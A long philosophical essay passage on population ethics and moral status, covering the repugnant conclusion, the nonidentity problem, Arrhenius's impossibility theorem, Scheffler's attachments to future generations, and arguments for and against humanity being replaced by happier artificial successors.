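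Refusing to add up interests does not solve this problem, because even when claims are compared one at a time, the utility monster has more to gain from each loaf than any human does. The double discount that kept the interests of insects from outweighing those of humanity would make the problem worse. If status rose in proportion to capacity, a being with a thousand times our capacity for welfare would count a million times as much as one of us. Sebo remarks that a population of beings like us would look like a utility monster to much smaller beings.

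Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes how a being could matter more than a human does. It might have much more of something that already matters morally, such as the capacity for pleasure, reasoning or friendship. It might have a valuable capacity that we can't imagine, as a sea turtle can't imagine cryptocurrency. Or it might be impossible to count. An artificial mind that could split into a hundred copies and later merge again might deserve the consideration due to one person, to a hundred or to some number in between, and it would be unclear how to apply "one person, one vote" to it.

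The usual defence against the first possibility is to set a threshold, like the minimum level of intelligence that Steinbock suggested. If everyone above it has full and equal status, a superhuman would be our equal, just as people who feel joy and misery intensely are the equals of calmer people. Schwitzgebel finds this equality attractive but points out that it may not settle what to do in practice. Utilitarians who would save a human before an animal of equal status because the human has more welfare at stake could save the monster before the human for the same reason.

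Anyone who proposes a threshold must also decide where to put it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to claim that humans are just above the line separating us from every other animal, and that there is no higher line. Their suspicion does not refute the claim, because a theory based on the ability to recognise moral reasons could explain why there is only one important line. Such a theory would still have to explain why greater skill in moral reasoning makes no difference, and what protects humans who lack the ability.

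One reader of Schwitzgebel's essay rejected ranking altogether. In the tradition that God made humans in his own image, dignity comes from God's act of creation and not from any ability, so nobody can have more of it by being cleverer or happier. The human-centred view has a secular version of this answer, since no insect or utility monster can be more human than we are. But people who treat both humanity and sentience as basic reasons for concern still have to weigh one against the other, and they cannot work out how many sentient insects would outweigh a person just from knowing that the person is human.

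## Applying a principle to future generations

Future people, like insects, are a hard case for a principle about welfare. They will be human like us, but our choices affect who they will be and how many of them there will be, as well as how well they live. For example, a government that chooses an energy policy partly determines which people will ever exist.

The numbers are also very large. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, calls 10¹⁶ a fairly conservative estimate of how many people will live in the future if humanity does not die out early. If each of them counts as much as we do, a policy that raises the risk of imminent extinction by one in ten million has an expected cost of a billion lives:

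10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁹

That is roughly as bad as a disaster that kills a tenth of the people alive today.

### Choices that decide who exists

Derek Parfit imagined a community that can either conserve its natural resources or use them up. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that. Almost everyone thinks the later drop in the quality of life gives the community some reason to conserve, but it is surprisingly hard to say whom depletion would harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out the difficulty, which runs roughly as follows:

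1. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a child a month later, they would have had a different child.
2. A policy on resources changes how people work, travel and meet. After two centuries, the people alive under depletion will almost certainly be different individuals from those who would have lived under conservation.
3. The people who live after depletion have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had conserved.
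4. Depletion is therefore not worse for them, and it isn't worse for anyone else.
5. A choice can be bad only if it is bad for someone.
6. Therefore, depletion is not bad.

Parfit illustrated the second step by asking how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. The same reasoning applies to climate change. Bramble notes that effective action would not benefit the people whom climate change threatens, because different people would be born instead.

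Some philosophers accept the conclusion. David Boonin thinks we resist it because when people have low welfare, someone has usually made them worse off, and we react the same way to this unusual case, in which nobody has. But philosophers have clearly understood this distinction for decades, and most of them still think depletion is wrong.

Others reply that we can wrong people without making them worse off. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and sell it into slavery. The child has a life worth living and owes its existence to the contract, yet the couple seem to have wronged it by violating its rights. It is less clear which right a community violates when its descendants are free but poor.

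Parfit himself rejected the fifth step. Suppose one woman is pregnant and can take a simple treatment that will prevent her child from having a disability. Another woman is not yet pregnant, and can avoid having a child with the same disability by waiting a few months to conceive. Only the pregnant woman can benefit a particular child, but both women seem to have equally strong reasons to act. Parfit called this the No-Difference View. The simplest way to explain it is to ignore who the people are and ask only which outcome contains more of what makes life worth living.

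### Three views and two populations

That idea leads to the total view, on which one population is better than another if it contains more total welfare. We can compare this view with its rivals using two populations. The small one has 10 billion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 80, and the large one has 900 billion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 1. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, so a life at 1 is barely worth living. Parfit pictured such a life as little more than muzak and potatoes.

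The small population has a total welfare of 800 billion and the large one has 900 billion, so the large population is better on the total view. However well off a population is, a large enough number of people at welfare 1 will have a greater total. The total view therefore implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

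The average view ranks populations by welfare per person, so it ranks the small population higher, with an average of 80 against 1. But it also ranks a million people in torment, each at −99, above one person in constant torment at −100, because the million have the higher average. Their world contains almost a million times as much misery.

On person-affecting views, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Greaves (2015), in *Person-affecting theories, part I*, quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". In a common version, the welfare of people who exist in only one of the two outcomes doesn't count. If the 10 billion would also be among the 900 billion, the small population is better, because their welfare would be 80 in it and only 1 in the large one. If nobody belongs to both populations,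 neither is better. For the same reason, depletion is no worse than conservation on this view.

Bramble describes a further problem. Imagine three worlds with two people each:

| World | Adam | Bill | Cassie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Does not exist |
| B | Does not exist | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | Does not exist | 2 |

If we compare two worlds by counting only the people who exist in both, B is better than A because Bill gains, C is better than B because Cassie gains, and A is better than C because Adam gains. Each world is then worse than one of the others, so there is no best choice.

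Philosophers have also tried to repair the total view with a critical level, a positive level of welfare that a life must exceed to make the world better. If that level is 10, the small population is worth 10 billion × 70, or 700 billion, and the large one is worth 900 billion × −9, or −8,100 billion. The view therefore avoids the repugnant conclusion. But adding a hundred people at welfare 1 lowers the value of the world by 900, while adding one person at −50 lowers it by 60. It would therefore be better to create one miserable person than a hundred people whose lives are worth living. Gustaf Arrhenius named such results the sadistic conclusion.

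Yew-Kwang Ng proposed that the number of people should matter less as a population grows. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) showed that this view, too, can favor adding a person with negative welfare over adding people with positive welfare. Suppose each additional person counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and we multiply the sum of these weights by average welfare. Start with one person at 100. Adding two people at 1 gives (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) × 34, or about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives (1 + 0.9) × 49.5, or about 94.

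### A route that does not start from the total view

Giving up the total view is not enough to escape the repugnant conclusion. Parfit's "mere addition paradox", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains, reaches it by steps that seem harmless. Begin with 10 billion people at 80:

1. Add another 10 billion people at 60 without affecting anyone else. They have good lives, so the result seems no worse than before.
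2. Now suppose all 20 billion people have 72 instead. Average welfare has risen from 70 to 72, total welfare has risen too, and everyone is equal, so this seems better.
3. Therefore, 20 billion people at 72 are better than 10 billion at 80.

After seven rounds of this kind there are 1.28 trillion people at 24, and further rounds with smaller steps bring everyone down to 1.

One can stop the argument at the first step by denying that adding good lives is always harmless. But it is hard to explain why it would be harmful when the new people are glad to be alive and nobody else notices them. One can also deny that "better than" carries over from step to step, but that makes it difficult to use the term to choose among several options.

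Parfit later suggested a different escape, that the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, may be worth more than any quantity of muzak and potatoes. No number of dreary lives could then make up for losing them. Arrhenius answered with a sequence of days, each only slightly worse than the one before, perhaps by a single pinprick. If some number of days at the top of the sequence is better than any number at the bottom, then somewhere in between, some number of one kind of day must be better than any number of the next kind, which is hard to believe if the two differ only by a pinprick.

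### An impossibility theorem

One might hope that a cleverer theory would avoid all these results. Arrhenius proved that no theory that ranks all possible populations by their members' welfare alone can meet the following six conditions:

1. If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
2. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a greater number of people who are worse off still.
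3. For some number of people, adding that many wonderful lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same number of lives that are all barely worth living.
4. The theory does not imply the repugnant conclusion.
5. The theory does not imply the sadistic conclusion, so it is never better to add bad lives than to add good ones.
6. An equal population is never worse than an unequal population of the same size with lower average welfare.

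The third condition prevents a theory from giving a single slightly bad life so much weight that no amount of happiness could make up for it.

The proof shows that the conditions rank populations in a circle. Let 1, 2, 3 and 4 be welfare levels at which life is barely worth living, and start with a huge population in which everyone is at 2. The sixth condition implies that this population is at least as good as one of the same size in which some people have wonderful lives, everyone else is at 1, and the average is below 2. The fifth implies that this second population is at least as good as one with the same wonderful lives and a single slightly bad life. The third implies that we can replace the bad life and some of the wonderful lives with lives at 4 without making things better. The second, fourth and sixth together imply that we can then replace the lives at 4 with a larger number of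 lives at 3, again without making things better.

This last population is therefore no better than the one in which everyone is at 2. But Arrhenius chooses the numbers so that the two populations are the same size and everyone in the last one is at 3 or higher. By the first condition, the last population must be better, which is a contradiction.

The proof assumes that we can compare any two populations. Arrhenius grants that some populations may be incomparable if values other than welfare, such as liberty, matter, but he sees no good reason to think so if only welfare counts.

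Accepting the repugnant conclusion removes this contradiction but not all similar ones. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved a similar theorem that replaces the fourth condition with a weaker one, which rules out the "very repugnant conclusion". For example, the total view ranks a population of a billion people in agony at −100 and a trillion people at 1 above the earlier population of 10 billion people at 80, because the first has a total of 900 billion and the second 800 billion. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion might still reject this.

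In *Population axiology*, Greaves writes that choosing among theories apparently means choosing which intuition to give up. This makes it hard to object to a principle merely because it has an unwelcome consequence in a population case. Critics must also show that the consequence is worse than those of rival principles.

### The joint statement of 2021

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), twenty-nine philosophers, economists and other researchers agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They also agree that the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other features are important and may be decisive in judging it. They do not endorse the total view, and they take no position on whether avoiding the repugnant conclusion counts in a theory's favour.

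Their reasons differ. Some distrust the intuition that the conclusion is repugnant. We can't really imagine hundreds of billions of people, we are bad at adding up small amounts, and we may picture ourselves in the population and prefer the better life for selfish reasons. We may also take "barely worth living" to mean a bad life.

Other signatories think the rival views don't avoid the problem. Suppose a trillion people have already lived miserable lives at −10, and we can add either 10 billion people at 80 or 900 billion at 1. The average would be about −9.1 with the smaller group and −4.8 with the larger one, so adding the larger group is better even on the average view. Another argument is that a population of the size Parfit imagined may never be possible, so the theories may agree about every choice we face.

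Some readers of a summary by Spears (2021), one of the signatories, objected that the statement relies on its authors' reputations. They said that nobody had surveyed the field and that thirty equally prominent researchers might have signed the opposite statement. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in other fields. The objection is fair if someone cites the statement as proof of a consensus, but it doesn't affect the arguments about large numbers or about the average view. Parfit himself had come to think it was a mistake to reject a strong argument merely because its conclusion seems implausible.

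### The same problems if only humans count

The examples so far involve only humans, so a person who thinks that being human is the only basic reason for concern still has to say whether depletion is wrong, and whether 900 billion humans at a welfare level of 1 are better than 10 billion at 80. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the repugnant conclusion is a problem for anyone, utilitarian or not, who thinks that welfare matters when other things are equal.

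A principle such as "all welfare matters equally" is general in more than one way. It applies across kinds of being, so a pig's pain counts as much as an equal human pain. It also applies across times and possible people, so welfare counts whenever it occurs and whoever turns out to have it. Someone could accept either kind of generality without the other. An animal advocate might care equally about all sentient beings that will exist whatever we do, but see no reason to create more of them. A humanist might give animals no weight, but want as much human happiness as possible over the next million years.

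| Unwelcome conclusion | Must the principle cover other kinds of being? | Must it cover possible people or animals? |
|---|---|---|
| Insects alive today outweigh humanity | Yes | No |
| 900 billion humans at 1 are better than 10 billion at 80 | No | Yes |
| A one-in-ten-million rise in the risk of extinction is as bad as the death of a tenth of humanity | No | Yes |
| Enough sheep with barely good lives are better than 10 billion flourishing humans | Yes | Yes |
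| Depletion is no worse than conservation | No | No, this comes from refusing to cover them |

The sheep example comes from Arrhenius, who notes that the large population in the repugnant conclusion could consist of animals if animals count. Every conclusion in the table except the last also depends on aggregation.

Treating pain in the year 2300 as equal to pain today leads to the repugnant conclusion only if one also thinks that an additional happy life makes the world better, which Narveson denied. People who care about humans as such can hold this extra belief just as easily as people who care about all sentient beings.

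The repugnant conclusion is therefore a poor reason to give up a wider principle for a human-centred view. Someone who switched because of the insects would avoid the first conclusion in the table and the one about sheep, but would still face the others.

### Scheffler's alternative

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks most of this debate starts in the wrong place. Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, argues that our existing attachments give us powerful reasons to want human generations to continue and flourish, and that these reasons do not depend on beneficence, the general aim of doing good. He describes four kinds:

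- **Love.** Many people love humanity, and the thought that it might suffer or die out distresses them, much as they would be distressed about a person they loved.
- **Interest.** Much of what we do, from scientific research to political reform, would lose some of its value if nobody lived after us.
- **Value.** We value singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes, so we want them to continue.
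- **Reciprocity.** Future people depend on us for their existence and their living conditions, and we depend on them because they help to make our own activities worthwhile.

These reasons deal with depletion easily. Someone who loves humanity wants whoever is alive in three hundred years to live well, and depletion frustrates that wish even if it makes no individual worse off. They also give nobody a reason to prefer the 900 billion, because we want our descendants to have music and friendship and would be disappointed if a vast number of people had only muzak and potatoes.

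Scheffler therefore denies that our concern for the future depends on first finding a satisfactory theory of population. He connects this concern with a disposition to preserve what we already value, a form of conservatism he shares with G. A. Cohen.

But Scheffler does not claim that our attachments are the only source of reasons. If beneficence also gives us some reason to make the world better, that part of morality still faces the paradoxes about population. His four reasons also give little guidance on how many people there should be. A government deciding whether to encourage people to have more children can't tell from a love of humanity whether 10 billion flourishing people are better than 5 billion.

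### Greaves's criticism

In a review of Scheffler's book, Greaves objects that Scheffler mostly describes our concern for future generations without justifying it. If he says we should worry about them because we love humanity, we can ask why we should love humanity. We can likewise ask why we should value singing and friendship. Greaves grants that the description has practical value, because people who discover that they already care about future generations may be more willing to act.

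Greaves poses a dilemma for the reasons of interest. If they are reasons of self-interest, we should protect future people because this makes our own lives more worthwhile. Greaves finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give that reason much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects the selfish reading and says that we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they matter to us. Greaves replies that the reasons of interest then add nothing to the other reasons. Either future people matter to us because we love humanity and value what people do, or they simply matter, as utilitarians have always said.

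Greaves also doubts that we should want to be needed by people who don't yet exist. It might be healthier to enjoy cycling to work or hanging out the laundry without worrying whether it benefits the future. She suggests that Scheffler has the order of explanation backwards: future people matter, we recognise this because we are fairly decent, and so we come to love humanity and value its future.

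Scheffler can answer the charge that he merely describes our psychology. He holds that valuing something involves seeing it as a source of reasons, and that we can be justified in seeing it that way. If Ann values her friendship with Ben, she has reasons to help him that strangers lack, and nobody would say that this is only a fact about her psychology. Bernard Williams's reply to critics of the human-centred view also applies here. If we can ask Scheffler why we should love humanity, we can also ask Greaves why we should promote welfare.

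There is also some evidence against Greaves's view that our love of humanity comes from recognising how much welfare the future could contain. If it did, we would expect it to grow with the total. Yet most people who want humanity to flourish don't want the 900 billion more than the 10 billion, and many find the idea repellent. Greaves could reply that people's feelings about such large numbers are unreliable, as some signatories of the joint statement believe.

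This defence works less well for people who don't share the attachments. Bramble imagines a generation that unanimously decides to be the last. Nobody in it wants children or cares whether humanity continues, though any later people would have had good lives. The decision seems very bad, and on the total view it is bad because of all the happiness that will never exist. Scheffler can say that we have reason to regret it because we love humanity, but his account seems to give the people making the decision no reason against it. If he says that they fail to appreciate something valuable, he relies on a value that does not depend on their attachments, and Greaves will ask what that value is.

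The strength of our attachments is a separate question. In an earlier book, *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler argued that in some ways we value future generations even more than our own. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023) challenges that argument, and our behaviour suggests that we value them much less than our own.

### Distant and much changed descendants

An account based on attachments has to explain how far into the future those attachments extend. In Parfit's example, what the community does causes no harm for two centuries, but the effects could last for thousands of years.

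Reasons of interest seem to weaken over such periods. A medical researcher needs there to be patients in fifty years, and a novelist may hope for readers in five hundred, but few projects would become pointless if humanity ended in a million years. Reciprocity weakens too, because people living then can hardly affect the worth of what we do now. Love of humanity may last longer, since people can love something that outlives everyone they know. Yet Scheffler himself thinks that we can't be attached to things that have never existed in the way we are to things that do exist. We directly love humanity as we know it, and our concern for distant people comes from wanting it to continue.

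A principle that counts welfare equally at all times gives us a reason to protect future people, however distant they are. Each generation's attachment to the next would be enough to protect them if every generation could repair what earlier ones had done. But people who inherit exhausted mines can't refill them, so we can't leave depletion for later generations to deal with.

Changes in our descendants are harder to deal with than their distance from us in time. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, questions Scheffler's insistence that we should think about future generations rather than future persons or sentient beings. The choice of words makes no difference for our grandchildren. But suppose that in a hundred thousand years our descendants have altered themselves so much that they live alone, feel no need for friends and find music meaningless, though they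 are happy in their own way. They would still belong to the chain of generations, but most of what we hoped to preserve would be gone. Our reasons of value would not favour their existence, and it is unclear whether they would still be the humanity we love.

Suppose instead that intelligent beings unrelated to us sing, joke and look after their friends. Our reasons of value seem to apply to them as much as to any human, but our love of humanity does not.

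Scheffler's partial answer is that human beings have always experimented with new ways of living, so someone who loves humanity should want that open-ended history to continue, without insisting that its later stages resemble our own. This allows for great change but leaves open when a change is so great that the history is no longer ours. The question hardly matters to a sentientist, for whom the solitary descendants count if they can feel, whatever their ancestry, but someone who cares about humans as such has to decide whether those descendants are still human.

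## Whether humanity could rightly be replaced by better-off successors

Descendants who live alone and find music meaningless would still be our descendants. A more radical possibility is that humanity comes to an end and other beings, who live better than we do, take its place. A short argument suggests that this would be an improvement:

1. Welfare matters equally, whoever has it.
2. Successors could get much more welfare than humans could from the same resources.
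3. Therefore, other things being equal, a world with successors in our place would be better than a world with us.

The case of better-off successors goes further than the comparison with insects. Sebo could accept that insects' interests outweigh ours and still put humans first for now, because only humans are able to help everyone else. Successors who reasoned better than we do could take over that work.

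Whether a world of happier successors would be better does not settle whether anyone may bring it about. One can agree that it is better for five patients to survive than one, and still deny that a surgeon may kill a healthy visitor to save the five with the visitor's organs. One can likewise deny that a government or company may kill eight billion people to make room for happier beings. But objections to murder would not apply if humanity ended because people stopped having children, since nobody's life would be cut short.

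### Shiller's proposal

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues for a peaceful ending of this kind. Shiller thinks that once we can design artificial creatures who live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them. One generation might have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation might be much smaller than the last. Taking part would be voluntary, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. Shiller claims only that this would be the "good and decent" thing for our species to do. He leaves open whether we would have a duty to do it, since people may have a right to decide what kind of children to have.

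He assumed that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including the capacity for happiness, and that we could easily leave out our worst traits. Evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, not to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly. Artificial creatures could be healthy, wise and good-humoured.

The moral part of the argument starts from the common judgment that depletion is wrong even though it changes who will exist. Shiller thinks anyone who accepts this should also accept that we ought to greatly improve the welfare of future generations when it costs us comparatively little. He gives two reasons:

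- Because our choices affect who will exist, we can only choose between a better-off group and a worse-off one. A rule against choosing the worse-off group is then also a rule in favour of choosing the better-off one.
- Almost every large policy will have some bad effects on the future. If benefits to future people had no weight, they could not make up for these harms, and we could hardly do anything.

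The argument from mixed effects is too weak to support Shiller's conclusion. A railway may pollute one valley and enrich another. Its benefits may make it permissible to build, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to make sacrifices to build it.

The argument about identity is harder to answer, but one could use our standard of living as a baseline. Leaving our successors much worse off than we are would be wrong, while leaving them much better off would be generous. Depletion would leave them below the baseline, but keeping the human species going would not. Shiller might call the baseline arbitrary, though it would fit his own modest conclusion, because people usually call generosity good and decent rather than required.

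It is also unclear whether extinction would be only a small loss to us. If Scheffler is right that many of our activities depend on later generations for their value, the size of the loss depends on whether artificial offspring could take the place of human ones in our lives. Some people would gladly teach their songs to an artificial child, while others would feel that everything they cared about was ending.

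Shiller considers the objection that human lives are better for their imperfections. He replies that we could give artificial creatures any imperfections that would do them good, even gambling problems or bad luck in love, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already. He also considers the suggestion that we should improve humans instead. He replies that it is probably easier to design a good life from scratch than to repair bodies that were not designed for repair, and that improved humans would still need food and space.

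The last objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world. Shiller thinks artificial creatures could differ from each other far more than humans do, but he allows that we might keep a token number of humans in small communities. Humanity would then survive, and the proposal would be about how many humans there should be. Many people who are horrified by extinction might tolerate a slow fall in population.

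The argument also applies to other animals. Shiller finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures, which would also end the suffering of wild animals, as that we should replace humanity. He accepts that readers may treat the argument as a reductio, showing that one of its assumptions must be false. They could then deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have, find something valuable in us that successors couldn't have, or hold that we owe future generations little.

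### Barnett's argument about delaying AI

Few people set out to defend replacement, but Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that many longtermists, who think that our effects on the distant future matter most, have principles that bring them close to it. Their usual case for delaying advanced AI runs roughly as follows:

1. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity would destroy nearly all the value of the future, whereas a few years' delay in technology would cost only a tiny part of it.
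2. Delaying AI makes such a catastrophe less likely.
3. Therefore, delaying AI is worth a very high cost to people alive today.

Barnett objects that the first step fits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid that killed all complex life would leave nobody to build a civilisation, but AI systems that killed or displaced us could build one themselves. If their lives were as good as ours, an impartial utilitarian would not regard the future as lost. Barnett concludes that the usual case rests on an unstated preference for the human species. He still thinks it would be terrible for the people alive at the time if AI killed them.

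His calculation about a pause shows how much this matters. Suppose a ten-year pause would reduce the risk of AI wiping us out from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die each year, and if medicine developed by AI could have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of everyone alive. The lower risk would save only 1% of everyone alive on average. If only present people count, the pause seems to do more harm than good.

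Counting future people reverses the result. If 10¹⁶ people will live after us, as Greaves estimated, reducing the risk by one percentage point saves an expected 10¹⁴ of them. But if AI successors would otherwise live equally good lives in their place, most of this gain disappears, and the 680 million deaths again outweigh the reduction in risk. The assumption that AI medicine could prevent every death for ten years is generous, but preventing far fewer deaths would give the same result.

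Barnett's critics answered that the claim that AI successors would live as well as humans is a strong one, and that he could not shift the burden of proof by calling doubts about it speciesist. Barnett replied that we know too little to assume that a civilisation of AIs would be better or worse than a human one. He acknowledged that one could make a consistent utilitarian case for delay, for example by arguing that the AIs would not be conscious, but thought that longtermists rarely presented evidence for this.

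This weakens Barnett's conclusion. A longtermist who fears that AI systems would fill the universe with factories that feel nothing is appealing to the value of sentience, not to a preference for humans. A utilitarian who doesn't know whether our successors would be happy also has some reason to wait, because humans who keep control can still create successors later, after finding out, while successors who felt nothing would be unlikely to bring us back. Barnett's argument does succeed against anyone who equates human extinction with the loss of all future value without asking what comes next.

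Barnett imagined two futures to show that most people don't care very much about the species as such. In one, everyone alive has a hundred years of utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans carries on the species. He suspected that most people would choose utopia. They probably would, but a century of happiness gives them a strong reason to choose it even if they care about the species. A better test of whether people care who comes after them would give everyone alive today the same life in both futures and change only the successors.

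### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to resist replacement that doesn't depend on doubts about the successors. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when we could replace it with something of greater value. Suppose a museum owns a painting worth 5 units of value and can get one worth 10 only by letting an artist paint over it. Someone who wants as much value as possible will agree, but a conservative of Cohen's kind may refuse, because we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for how much value it has. Cohen recognised that this bias can mean giving up greater value.

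Cohen's view is easiest to accept when we think of people. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a utilitarian reply to him, gives the example of a button that would replace your spouse or children with slightly better ones. Hardly anyone would press it. A utilitarian can say that love explains this reaction, and that we are lucky to have such attachments even though they bias us. Cohen distinguished valuing something because of its special relation to you from valuing it as the particular thing it is. The second attitude could give us a reason to keep a painting even if none of us has a personal tie to it.

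Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge actions by their consequences can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. The old painting might then be worth 12, so keeping it would produce the most value. Humanity has a long history that newly made beings would lack, so the same reasoning might count against replacing us. But that history would only add to the value of keeping humanity, and enough extra happiness among our successors would outweigh it.

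Cohen's bias also has limits. If we gave existing things three times their usual weight, the old painting would count for 15 and outweigh its replacement, but successors with a thousand times our welfare would still far outweigh us. To protect humanity from them, the bias would have to be much stronger than the cases of slightly better paintings and spouses suggest.

It is also unclear what we would be conserving. The humans alive today will die whether or not successors follow them, and the humans of the next century don't exist yet. Cohen's view supports creating more humans only if humanity itself, meaning the species or its way of life, is an existing thing with value of its own. Many people do think of humanity this way, as they do of a language or a forest. Their concern for it is then derived from a principle about everything valuable that exists. Once the successors existed, the same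 principle would protect them too, even from humans who wanted to replace them.

### Fairness between groups

In *Group prioritarianism*, Frank Hong (2024) tries to defend humanity by appealing only to welfare. He starts from Nozick's utility monster and from Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's suggestion that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries". Such minds might need few resources to run and live through hundreds of years of experience in a short time. Hong supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten successors, each with 100 times as much welfare.

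If it is always better to replace one happy human with ten such successors, we can start with 100 humans and replace them one at a time. Every step is an improvement, so the best world has no humans in it. The table shows why it is hard to object to a single step. It gives the human a welfare of 1, the highest a human can reach.

| View | Value of one human | Value of ten successors |
|---|---|---|
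| Add up welfare | 1 | 1,000 |
| Take the average | 1 | 100 |
| Give extra weight to the worse off, by adding up square roots | 1 | 100 |
| Ignore any welfare above the human maximum | 1 | 10 |

Critical-level views also imply that replacement would be better, unless they set the critical level above the successors' welfare. Strict person-affecting views do not, because replacement makes nobody better off. On these views the two worlds are incomparable, so replacing us would be neither better nor worse than carrying on.

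Hong wanted a theory on which replacement is worse. His idea is to give priority to worse-off groups as well as worse-off individuals. He adds up the welfare of each group, applies a function that rises more and more slowly, and adds the results. With the square root as the function, the value of a world is

√(total welfare of humans) + √(total welfare of successors).

Suppose humans get *x* percent of all resources and successors get the rest, and successors produce 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit. The value is then √*x* + √(1,000 × (100 − *x*)), which is highest when *x* is about 0.1. If the Earth's resources can support 8 billion people, humans should therefore keep enough for 8 million. If logarithms replace the square roots, humans should get half the resources, however efficient the successors are.

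The square-root version protects humanity very weakly. The value is about 316.4 with the best division and about 316.2 with no humans, so human extinction makes the world only 0.05% worse. Almost any other consideration could outweigh this loss. The logarithm gives far more protection, but Hong offers no independent reason to prefer it.

The theory also needs a way to decide what counts as a group. If everyone were a group of one, it would become ordinary priority for worse-off individuals, and successors would replace us, as they would if humans and successors formed a single group. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those whose differences help to explain large gaps in welfare, and that our judgments about fair distribution should guide how we identify them. But one of those judgments is that humanity should survive, so a person who doubts it may think the theory is circular. Other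 species could also count as groups. If a million species each counted as one, the logarithmic version would give humans a millionth of the resources.

Hong also has to avoid implying that merely splitting one group into two improves the world. He therefore holds that worlds with different groups are incomparable. It follows that we have no reason to create successors, which he welcomes, but also that oppressing people until they form a separate group does not make the world worse, which he admits is unsavoury. There is another awkward result if the function flattens out faster than a logarithm. Suppose a world contains a few extremely happy royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. It can then be better to create one more royal with an okay life than to double the welfare of everyone in the large population.

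His motivating examples are more persuasive than the formula. Many people would object to a shopping mall that slightly benefited a thousand shoppers but wiped out the last hundred polar bears. Fairness to groups is one possible explanation. On this account, humans deserve protection for the same reason as polar bears, and being human has no special importance.

### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans, but she opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she objects to philosophies that require her to give up this preference.

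She does not want humanity to stay as it is, and would accept very gradual improvement as long as each generation descended from the last and was endorsed by it. In her example, chimpanzees could have accepted evolving into humans, but they would have had good reason to object if the llamas they raised for meat had become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilised them and taken over the planet.

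Panickssery describes the preference for humans as hardwired by biology. One reader replied that he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. Another thought the comparison was unfair, because aggression undermines our other aims while a preference for humans need not. The first reader answered that a preference for humans would undermine his other aims, since he also wanted as much happiness and variety in the world as possible, and a world reserved for humans might have less of both.

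Whether a preference is inborn has little bearing on whether we should act on it. Parental love and aggression are both products of evolution, but we endorse parental love and restrain aggression after thinking about what they lead to. Panickssery can say that she has thought about her preference and still endorses it. This is close to Bernard Williams's answer to the benevolent aliens, and it has the same limit, because the successors could be equally justified in preferring their own kind.

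The comparison with families also fits some kinds of replacement better than others. Killing or sterilising relatives wrongs particular people. If everyone freely chose to have artificial children, as Shiller proposes, relatives would lose only the human grandchildren they had hoped for. Some of Panickssery's readers thought we might come to love artificial children as much as human ones. If we did, a preference for our own kind would no longer clearly count against artificial children.

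Some forms of utilitarianism also give weight to such preferences. A person-affecting preference utilitarian wants to satisfy the preferences of people who exist, and sees no value in creating new beings to satisfy theirs. Most people alive today almost certainly want humanity to continue, so on this view replacing it would be bad however happy the successors were, even if humans are not special.

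The protection depends on the preference, so if a generation came to want successors instead of children, the view would support replacement. Other preferences also count, and Barnett thinks many people would care more about living longer than about who inherits the Earth. Ng's argument also gives us reason to leave out wishes about what happens after one's death when we add up what people want. Like the wish about a stranger's migraines, such a wish may make no difference to how well the person's own life goes.

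### Whether successors would have welfare

The replacement argument fails if welfare requires feeling and the successors feel nothing. *Should The Future Be Human?* raises this doubt about present AI systems, because consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves and the systems have nothing resembling them. It also discusses whether many copies of one system working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind, and whether they would care about art. Any intelligent system might study physics, because physics is useful for almost every goal, but music may depend on peculiarities of human beings.

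If the successors are not conscious, a sentientist has nothing to value in them. But a happy hive mind without music could still have a great deal of welfare, so someone who objects to it is relying on a value other than welfare, such as Scheffler's wish that the things we care about should continue.

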